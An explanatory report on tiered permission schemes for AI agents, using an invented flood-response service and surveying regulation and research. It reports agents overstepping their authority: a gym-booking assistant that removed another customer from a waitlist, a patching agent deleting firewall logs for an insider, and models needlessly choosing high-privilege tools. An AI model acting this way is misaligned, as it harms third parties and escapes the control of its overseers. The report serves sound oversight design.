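# Tiered permissions for AI agents in medicine, vehicles and defence

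## What are tiered permissions, and why not give an agent one level of trust?

Tiered permissions are rules that sort an artificial intelligence (AI) system's actions by the human consent each one needs. The system takes some actions alone, takes others only after a designated person or body has agreed, and never takes the rest. Hospitals organise their staff in roughly this way. A nurse takes a patient's temperature without asking anyone, gives most medicines only on a prescriber's order, and does not perform surgery. The same arrangement can apply to AI agents, which act on records, machines and other software as well as answering questions.

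An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing steps and using tools to carry them out. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States described the usual parts of an agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The main part is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. It works with external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The person who sets up the agent gives it a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and leaves the steps to the agent. Some agents start other agents and hand them parts of the task. According to the six agencies, such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

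The model only produces text. It receives a list of tools with descriptions, and when a step needs one, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and the values to use. A host program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model may then revise its plan. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly as any request that comes through the model and makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information, so looking up a file and paying a bill both count.

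Authority matters at the tool call because a plan has no effect on the outside world until the call goes out, and some effects can't be undone. The call is also the first thing concrete enough to check. It specifies one operation on one object, while the user's instruction may have specified only a goal ("sort out these tickets"). Surapani and colleagues therefore want a decision at every call. They treat the model's choice of tool as a proposal that a component outside the model, called the enforcement point, must accept or refuse.

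### An invented emergency service

An invented example recurs throughout this report. A regional emergency service runs four agents whose work involves medicine, road vehicles and defence. Each domain has its own rules and its own people who may approve actions.

| Agent | What it may do alone | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read incident reports; call the other three agents | Nothing | Nobody |
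| Triage agent | Read patient records; recommend a ranking of patients | Nothing | Nobody |
| Vehicle agent | Reroute an ambulance | Entering a closed road | A remote operator |
| Defence liaison agent | Ask about military airspace | Requesting a surveillance flight | A military officer |

Suppose a river floods a valley town at night. The coordinator reads the incident reports, then calls the triage agent to rank the injured, the vehicle agent to find routes, and the defence liaison agent to check whether military aircraft are using the airspace over the valley. Any action the table leaves out falls into the top tier, so the agents may not take it. For instance, the triage agent may recommend that one patient go first, but a clinician decides the order.

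### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between authority, permission and approval, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Authority is all the resources an agent may access and all the effects it may produce. A permission is a single rule within that authority that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or expands the agent's initial authority. In the flood, the vehicle agent has a standing permission to reroute ambulances, but to use a closed road it needs the remote operator's approval for that road and that journey.

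Systems made room for human judgement long before AI agents. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule was meant to prompt a person to consider whether the access was necessary. They used an airline to illustrate the need for different levels of authority. A reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers the clerk can name, but the airline may not want the clerk to print the whole passenger list. If the police ask for that list, the request should go to the right level of management first.

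None of these terms describes what an agent is technically able to do. Zhou and Zhang point out that the tools available to an agent determine what it can invoke, while authorisation determines what it is allowed to invoke. Software can let an agent do more than the rules allow. For example, the emergency service's technicians might give the triage agent a login that can both read and write patient records, because the records system offers no other kind. The agent could then overwrite a diagnosis, although it is only allowed to recommend a ranking. An instruction not to write to the records would make this mistake less likely, but the agent would still be able to make it.

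An agent can complete its task while exceeding its authority. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant whose user wanted to reserve gym classes. The assistant did what the user asked, but it made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The notice is second-hand and gives no technical account of how the assistant did this.

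Permissions also have limits that are easy to overlook. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It may process the records on an outside company's server, pass the draft to a second agent for review and send the result to a named recipient. Each step needs its own permission, since permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Leakage occurs when a permission granted for one function takes effect in another without the consent of the people responsible for the second.

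### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection into a computer system. Three of them explain most of the structure of tiered permissions.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle with the military rule of "need to know". In the emergency service, it means that the triage agent has no access to road tools and the vehicle agent has no access to patient records, however well either might behave with them.

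Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, every time. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, from six agencies, describes the same fault in agents. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" to run actions that nobody would authorise now. In the guidance's hypothetical example, an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent that relies on stored decisions, and reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. In the flooded valley, complete mediation means that an operator's approval to use a closed road at nine o'clock does not permit its use at eleven, when the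 water has risen.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, so that different people or programs can hold them and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The middle tier of a permission scheme applies this principle. The defence liaison agent can prepare a request for a surveillance flight, but the officer must approve it. The protection disappears if the agent can also give that approval, for example by using the officer's login.

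The two authors offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and some of them are harder to apply to agents. Least privilege depends on knowing what a job requires, but Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often discovers this as it works, and that two plans for the same goal may need different resources and disclose different things. Complete mediation is also harder because one call can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call may not cover the later ones. Designers can still aim to follow the principles, but they have to decide which component checks what, and when.

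### Why one level of trust fails

A single level of trust would be far easier to manage, because the service would decide how much it trusts its agents and apply that level to everything they do.

In an invented example, the four agents attempt 500 tool calls during the flood. Of these, 440 look something up or pass a request to another agent, 56 reroute an ambulance, three would send an ambulance into a closed road and one would request a surveillance flight. If the service trusts no call, people must confirm all 500. At 20 seconds each, that takes about two and three-quarter hours, while ambulances wait. If the service trusts every call, nobody checks the three that could put a crew in floodwater or the one that could divert a military aircraft. Any single level in between would still treat a look-up the same as a call that sends an ambulance into a closed road. With tiers, people confirm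 only those four calls and the other 496 go through.

The six agencies use hypothetical but plausible scenarios to show the risk of giving an agent too much access. In one, an organisation gives a patching agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though that isn't part of its purpose and the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. Security engineers call a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it a confused deputy. In another scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve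 payments.

The best argument for giving an agent a single high level of trust is that a capable model will choose the narrow tool unprompted when it is enough, so nobody needs to take the wide one away. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated tasks in eight areas of work, including healthcare and infrastructure. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models judged whether each tool could do the job alone, and human reviewers then audited those judgements. For a question about a calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also reach emails and files. The agent could use all six tools, which amounts to a single level of trust. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every sufficient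 lower-privilege one. They also made the lower-privilege tools fail occasionally for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection.

Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of the tasks. Rates varied widely, from below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Even the more restrained models could become less so when tools failed. GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Telling the models to prefer lower privileges had a limited effect once tools began to fail, while further training to do so reduced needless use substantially.

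The scoring is debatable, since a technician whose first two tools had timed out might also try the master key, and few people would call that reckless. Newer versions of several of these models are also in use, and their rates may be lower. Neither point justifies a single level of trust for an emergency service, where connections fail on the same nights that mistakes do the most harm. Most researchers seem to agree. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model.

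A single low level of trust has more official support. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. This is sound advice for an office that can leave everything else to its staff. The emergency service could not follow it and keep its triage agent, since patient records are sensitive even when the agent only reads them. Surapani and colleagues also warn that heavy governance leads staff to set up "shadow agents" with shared passwords or their own logins, so the organisation can no longer tell which agent did what. The agencies recommend in the same guidance that approval become more demanding as the stakes of an action rise, so they do not rely on a flat limit either.

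Tiers are harder to define than a single level of trust because somebody has to decide what counts as one action. Existing permissions are often too coarse for this. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a standard permission to send email, which specifies neither the recipient nor the task the message is meant to serve. The vehicle agent's permission to reroute an ambulance is also too coarse, because it covers both a detour round a traffic jam and a detour that takes the only ambulance out of a district for an hour.

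## How is an action assigned to a tier?

Most schemes sort actions by what could happen if they go wrong. Designers ask whether the action can be undone, how much harm an error would do, how sensitive the data are, and whether the effect reaches people or systems outside the organisation. The answers depend on each use of a tool, since the same email tool can send a rota to a colleague or a patient list to a newspaper.

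### The criteria

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents but reports no experiments. It defines reversibility as the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. It calls for stricter control over sending an email than over drafting one, and over deleting a database than over flagging an entry in it. A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. A records system may keep the old version of a diagnosis, but restoring it does not help a patient who has already received the wrong drug.

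They call the second criterion, harm, "criticality", meaning the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it fails. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage alone. It also notes that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain.

Sensitivity needs its own test because reading data changes nothing and so looks harmless on the first two tests. Tomašev and colleagues consider how much background information a task requires and how private it is. An agent that needs a patient's history to do its job can expose that history, whereas one that only converts map coordinates has no private information to expose.

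*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that assigns tiers by the fourth criterion, whether an effect reaches outside. Without asking the user, the agent can use built-in internal tools to search its memory, manage its workspace and pass tasks to other agents. External tools include file operations, calls to outside services and anything the user has installed. By default, the user must approve each external call after seeing the proposed action and its details in a chat message or on a web page.

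Zhu and colleagues justify the free tier by arguing that internal tools cannot affect systems outside the agent. But their list of pre-authorised tools includes one that sends outbound messages, and nobody can take back a message that someone has read. The paper classes tools as internal or external by where they came from, which only roughly predicts whether they will affect anything outside the agent.

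*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that sets an agent's editing permissions by folder. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a computing job. The developers added the rule about other folders after trying the system, because an unconfirmed edit to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. Such an edit passes all four tests above, because it changes only a line or two of a text file, is easy to reverse, involves no private data and affects only the user's machine. A sound scheme therefore also needs a test for whether an action would change the rules that assign later actions to tiers.

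### From criteria to tiers

Once a designer has judged an action, it needs a form of consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes three. Some actions run automatically. For others, the agent notifies the user and allows a short time to cancel. The rest wait for approval. The user can set the thresholds between these forms, or the system can learn them.

Notification treats silence as consent. This works when an email sits in the outbox for a minute while its author is at the desk, but a dispatcher who is on the telephone when a notice appears is counted as agreeing to something they haven't seen. Learned thresholds are unreliable in new conditions. A dispatcher's approval of a hundred detours on dry roads is no evidence that they would approve one on a flooded road.

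Some systems let the agent work until a warning sign stops it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical signs. Low confidence is the least dependable of these. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, so an agent that is sure of a bad route would not trigger this check.

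Mondaq's Chinese legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* recommends spot checks afterwards for low-risk work and confirmation at key points for medium-risk work. For high-risk or irreversible work, it recommends prior approval, review by two people, or leaving the action entirely to a human. It also lists a field's tolerance for mistakes as a factor, and includes medicine, finance and critical infrastructure operations among the fields with low tolerance.

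Commercial products are often cruder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several that request approval for a tool as a whole, whatever the exact command, so one answer may cover both listing a folder and emptying it. Others let users write rules for which actions are allowed, need approval or are forbidden. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for permission systems and compared five commercial agents. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which cites their survey, the commercial agents often left users to choose between approving actions manually, which is burdensome, and letting a language model decide.

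### Tiers for actions, agents and domains

The schemes so far assign a tier to each action, but an organisation can also grade the agent itself. The Mondaq commentary suggests four classes, from an assistant that only reads and summarises internal documents to an agent that can make payments, commit the firm to contracts or give medical advice. Agents in the top two classes need stricter approval, pre-launch tests and continuous monitoring. Grading agents helps a firm decide whether to deploy one, but it is less useful afterwards because a top-class agent still spends much of its time on look-ups that need no approval.

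Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent's grade change with its record. An agent with a poor reputation would face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. They acknowledge that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. To counter this, they propose separate credentials for each skill, issued by other agents, and scores for how an agent works as well as for its results. Even without such inflation, a good record may be weak evidence about a new kind of task, as when a vehicle agent that has chosen a thousand good detours in town must choose one on mountain roads in a flood.

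A tier can also apply to a whole domain. Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions for routine, low-harm tasks that are easy to reverse, and an agent might earn these through a safety certificate or its reputation. In healthcare and critical infrastructure, they want permissions that adapt to risk. The agent gets access only when a task needs it and only while the task lasts, and where appropriate a person or a third party must approve first. A domain-wide rule is simple to administer and ensures that nobody overlooks the dangerous cases, but it also restricts trivial tasks, such as sending a reminder about a clinic appointment.

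These approaches work best together. The domain determines who may approve, the agent's grade limits what it can do, and the action determines whether a given call needs consent. Where they conflict, the strictest should apply, because whoever set one may not have known about the others.

Nobody appears to have published a single scheme that sorts actions across medicine, road vehicles and defence. The closest is a Chinese guide for AI assistants from June 2026, which the news site Xinhuanet issued with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other bodies. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that the guide grades an assistant's security from L1 to L5 and adds rules for three fields. In government work, data must stay within their own domain. In finance, a person must review any operation that moves money. In medicine, an assistant's advice may not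 replace a licensed doctor's, and patient data must be strictly isolated. The grades measure how well an assistant resists attack, so a high grade does not by itself permit any action.

### China's Implementation Opinions

Chinese regulators have made a division of actions part of national policy. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document names 19 areas of use. In the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and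 loss of control.

Point 6 of China's policy framework for AI agents, translated in full alongside Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them, and the agent may not exceed what the user has authorised. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between the three kinds but does not define them, so it does not settle whether an agent may pay a bill or delete a file without being asked.

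Point 11 treats sectors differently. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide where agents may operate, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A self-regulatory pact on agents followed in November, launched by 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a newspaper report, 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

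The Opinions have limited legal force. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* describes them as a policy document, and point 6 sets no penalty for an agent that makes a decision it should have left to the user. Binding duties come from China's existing requirements for AI and algorithms, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that breaches can bring fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), shutdown orders and the loss of a business licence. More binding duties may follow, because the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, includes support for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, though it does not list defence.

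The Opinions also assume that the user is the right person to ask. Chinese lawyers disagree about this even for shopping. Some courts have required "dual authorisation", under which an outside application needs consent from both the user and the platform that holds the user's data. In *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, 冀 (2026) argues that a user's clear and specific authorisation should be enough for an agent working within that user's own account. He cites an American appeal court's decision in August 2026 to lift a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon. The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site.

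His argument is persuasive for someone buying a book, but it does not apply to the emergency service. The dispatchers are the users there, and they have no right to approve a closed road or a military flight. A scheme for such a service has to name an approver for each action.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) calls that framework bottom-up and the Chinese document top-down, with the state choosing the priority areas.

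### Six actions in the flood

The table applies the four criteria to six actions that the emergency service's agents might attempt on the night of the flood. Both the service and the judgements are invented.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm from an error | Data | Effect outside the service | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an incident report | Nothing to undo | Low | Ordinary | None | Alone |
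| Read an injured person's record | A disclosure is permanent | Moderate | Highly sensitive | None, if the data stay put | Alone |
| Reroute an ambulance round a traffic jam | Yes, at the cost of minutes | Usually low | Ordinary | Slight | Alone |
| Send an ambulance into a closed road | Perhaps not | Severe | Ordinary | Crew and patient at risk | Remote operator approves |
| Request a surveillance flight | Until the aircraft leaves | Moderate | Some military data | Diverts an aircraft | Military officer approves |
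| Overwrite a diagnosis | On screen, yes | Severe | Highly sensitive | Misleads the hospital | Never |

The criteria conflict in the second row. Reading a record does not change it, which is a reason to let the agent proceed alone, but the data are among the most sensitive, which is a reason to ask a clinician. If the strictest criterion always decided the tier, a clinician would have to approve every look-up. With 40 people injured, five look-ups each and 20 seconds per approval, the approvals would take a clinician more than an hour during the emergency.

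The service can avoid the choice by dividing the action. It can let the triage agent read only the records of people named in the incident reports. Similarly, it can leave ordinary detours in the lowest tier but require the remote operator's approval for any that would leave a district without an ambulance. Each division adds a rule that someone has to maintain, so an action is worth dividing only when its parts differ a good deal in risk.

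In the last row, a technician can restore an overwritten diagnosis in seconds, so a scheme based only on reversibility would let the agent go ahead. But harm occurs if a doctor acts on the false entry before the correction.

### Why a ban should come before a score

Some designers would replace such judgements with a number, such as a simple risk score that multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do. If the triage agent would get one diagnosis in 1,000 wrong, and the service rates the harm at 50 on a scale of 100, the score is 0.05. If the vehicle agent picks a poor detour one time in 20, with a harm of 2, the score is 0.1. On these figures, overwriting a diagnosis is half as risky as a detour the vehicle agent already makes on its own, so a system that followed the score would let the triage agent overwrite diagnoses without asking.

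Even if the arithmetic were correct, the conclusion would still be wrong, because the score doesn't account for who is responsible for the decision. The service forbids the agent to change a diagnosis because a clinician is responsible for it and nobody has handed that responsibility over. The score's inputs may also be unreliable. The error rate may come from quiet days, and an attacker who can influence an input can lower the score.

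*A Two-Dimensional Framework* prevents the problem by setting an order of checks. The system first blocks the actions that a rule forbids, and no later check can reverse this. It then allows the actions that a rule permits and sends the rest to a person. A score can still help with the actions that no rule forbids. An error in the score might make the system ask a person needlessly or fail to ask when it should, but it could not allow a forbidden action.

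Some evidence supports using risk scores. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites RTBAS, a system that asks for approval according to estimated risk and reportedly prevented all the targeted attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. This is a good reason to use risk estimates to decide how often to interrupt someone, but it is not evidence about whether the agent has the right to make a particular decision.

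The main objection to bans is that they can be wrong in a particular case. The triage agent, which is banned from changing records, might notice that one gives the wrong blood group while every clinician is busy. A well-designed scheme offers a permitted alternative, such as flagging the entry without changing it. If clinicians find the ban too broad, they can rewrite it after the flood, when they have time to think about what else the change would allow.

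*A Two-Dimensional Framework* sends unlisted actions to a person, whereas the emergency service forbids them. Sending them to a person is more flexible, but it assumes that whoever receives the question has the authority to answer it. For example, a dispatcher who sees an unfamiliar request about a military aircraft may approve it without having that authority.

### Approving a goal

A person who approves a goal has usually not seen the steps needed to reach it. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai on a budget of 5,000. The agent may have to read a calendar, check identity details, compare prices, submit an order, pay for it and enter the trip in the calendar. Later it may need to change the ticket or claim a refund. Reading the calendar and making the payment belong in different tiers, but the request mentions neither. 冀 notes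 that, legally, a single general authorisation may not match what a particular task involves, which may make it hard for the parties to establish what the user agreed to.

In the flooded valley, the incident commander might approve the goal of moving 11 residents from a care home to hospital. The vehicle agent then finds that the only route uses a closed road. The commander's approval does not cover that road, because the commander did not know about it at the time and the decision belongs to the remote operator in any case. If the agents also request a surveillance flight to look for a safer route, the military officer must approve it separately.

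Approving a plan is better than approving a goal, but a plan can still omit the details that determine an action's tier. In SemaClaw, a coordinating agent lists all the subtasks before any other agent starts work. A person would learn far more from that list than from the goal alone. But each entry contains only an agent's name, a written instruction and the subtasks that must be done first. The agents choose their tool calls later, and the tier depends on those calls.

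A plan can also go ahead after its assumptions have failed. SemaClaw's scheduler starts a subtask once the earlier ones have finished, failed or run out of time, so that one fault does not hold up everything else. Suppose the plan for the care home called for checking the water depth before the drive. If the depth sensor returned no reading, the scheduler would still start the driving subtask, even though anyone who approved the plan would have expected a reading first. The remote operator must therefore decide whether to allow the vehicle onto the road at the time the vehicle agent asks to enter it, using the latest information about the water.

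## Who may approve what in medical triage and treatment?

Triage means deciding which patients receive care first when staff cannot treat everyone at once. During a flood, for example, a triage agent may recommend an order, but a clinician decides it. Medical regulators similarly distinguish software that supports a clinician's decision from software that replaces it. However, they grade the whole product, whereas a tiered scheme grades each action, and they do not specify in their grades who must approve each step.

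### The international risk matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) grades software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The grade depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A serious condition progresses moderately, is often curable and does not normally need urgent treatment to prevent those outcomes. A non-serious condition develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

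Output informs care if it sets out options or gathers facts but doesn't prompt any action soon. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, and IMDRF includes triage in this category. At the highest level, output treats or diagnoses, and staff act on it immediately or soon afterwards. One example is software that distinguishes between two kinds of stroke so that doctors can choose the treatment.

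| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients and Category I the least.

The same ranking can fall into different categories depending on how clinicians use it. Suppose the triage agent ranks critically injured patients. If a nurse reads the ranking as background before making her own assessment, it informs care and belongs in Category II. If she uses it to choose whom to examine next, it drives care and belongs in Category III. If the agent also diagnoses internal bleeding and the crew treats a patient based on that diagnosis, the software belongs in Category IV.

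The nurse's screen can look the same in the first two cases, because the category depends on what the manufacturer says the software is for. A nurse with 40 patients may gradually go from consulting the list to obeying it without anyone revising that statement. A hospital that has approved the agent as a source of background information should therefore check how staff use it on a busy night.

The category also depends on the user's training. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without a specialist's support. Software whose ranking of moderately injured patients drives care is in Category II if a nurse uses it, but in Category III if the user is a dispatcher with no medical training.

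The matrix has limits as a basis for permissions. IMDRF offers it as a common vocabulary, not as a replacement for any country's own classification, though regulators still build on it, as IMDRF (2025) did in a document on software risk. It also has no column for the approver, so the emergency service would have to add one. The service could, for example, let a nurse act on Category II output but require a named physician to confirm any Category IV output before treatment starts.

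### Decision support in the United States

American law starts from whether the software is a medical device at all. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of that exemption on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January and still lists it as final. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

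- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-type tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
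- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes closest to a rule about approval, because it concerns whether the person who signs off can disagree in practice. The FDA wants developers to explain in plain language what data the software used, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what patient information is missing. It also warns against overloading the reader and says some developers may need to test whether professionals can use the explanation.

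Clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions may not have time to read an explanation, so the FDA holds that software for these decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. A clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

In several of the FDA's examples, whether the agency enforces its device rules depends only on the time frame. It does not intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the rules apply. Similarly, the agency would leave alone a program that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident.

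In one example that closely resembles the flood, a program takes a radiologist's findings and other details about a stroke patient and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA classes the program as a device because the decision is urgent and the output is specific, even though the program analyses no images itself and is meant for professionals. The triage agent's ranking would almost certainly be a device as well. It would still be allowed if the developer met the FDA's requirements for devices, but the hospital would have to decide who may act on the ranking.

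The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, the National Law Review reported, software failed the third condition if it gave a specific treatment instruction or supported a time-critical decision. The agency still objects to specific instructions in principle, but it will not enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible, since adding two bad antibiotics to the one suitable choice would not improve the recommendation. It does make the reviewer's job harder, because someone shown a single answer is less likely to consider alternatives and more likely to simply accept it.

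The guidance also does not specify who must approve a recommendation. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists as health professionals, along with physicians. Software can therefore recommend a treatment to a health professional who has no authority to order it.

### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose. They include systems that triage emergency patients, classify emergency calls, or dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid or set their priority. This could also cover the vehicle agent if it decides which patient an ambulance reaches first, because that decision sets a dispatch priority.

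High-risk systems are legal, but their providers will have to meet extra obligations, such as managing risks and making human oversight possible. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

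A triage system could fall on either side of that division. Eglovitch (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that such systems may also be medical devices, in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The later date would apply to a triage system that needs an independent assessor's approval as a device.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Adding a reviewer to a triage system in the EU helps the provider meet its obligations but does not remove them. In the United States, by contrast, a developer can take software outside device regulation partly by making its reasoning easy to review.

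The American rule gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations, which makes a professional's approval more meaningful. Its weakness is that it depends on what the software enables a professional to do, and the professional may never open the explanation. The European rule does not rely on professionals reading the explanation, but it gives developers less reason to write a good one. The difference matters most in routine care, since the FDA's exemption excludes urgent decisions and emergency triage is therefore regulated in both places.

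The Commission and IMDRF also disagree about combined systems. IMDRF keeps each piece of software in its own category even when it connects to others. Osborne Clarke explains that the Commission's draft lets regulators treat several connected AI systems as one, which is high-risk if any of its modules is. On that reading, the triage agent could bring the emergency service's other three agents into the high-risk class. The Commission's approach suits agents better, because the coordinator can pass the vehicle agent a ranking labelled by its developer as background information, and the vehicle agent may then use that ranking to send ambulances.

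### How accurate is AI triage?

The less accurate a triage model is, the more errors the approving clinician has to catch. OwnYourAI's *Regulating AI-Driven Triage*, a vendor's summary of research on European law, puts the accuracy of large language models at roughly 70–90%. It gives other common AI models an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75 to 0.95. For a model that separates urgent from non-urgent patients, the AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures are second-hand and cover a wide range, so they are a rough guide at best.

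Even a reliable accuracy figure is not enough to decide whether an agent may rank patients alone. With 40 injured people, 90% accuracy means four wrong classifications and 70% means 12, but the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose five of the 40 are in immediate danger. A program that labelled nobody urgent would be right about the other 35 and score 87.5%, near the top of the reported range, but would miss all five. A hospital should ask how often the agent rates an urgent patient as non-urgent, and how often clinicians make the same mistake under the same conditions.

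### AI agents that check one another

Some researchers have tried to catch errors by adding more AI. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built TAO, a system that imitates a hospital's hierarchy. Language models play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist on three tiers, and difficult cases move to higher tiers.

A model called the recruiter reads the case and chooses the kinds of expertise needed. Another model, the router, assigns each agent to a tier and submits the case. Every agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a flag set to 1 if it recommends escalation and 0 otherwise. Agents on the same tier may discuss the case before reaching a conclusion.

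A tier triggers an escalation if any one of its agents raises a flag or if the tier agrees to escalate as a group. The designers can also let the tier above accept or refuse the case. The rule is then:

**Case moves up = (any agent's flag = 1 or group flag = 1) and the tier above accepts**

If the tier above refuses a case, it goes back to the tier below with feedback. A final model weighs all the opinions and writes a risk level, an explanation and recommendations. TAO cannot recruit new agents partway through, so a problem that emerges late may have no suitable specialist above it.

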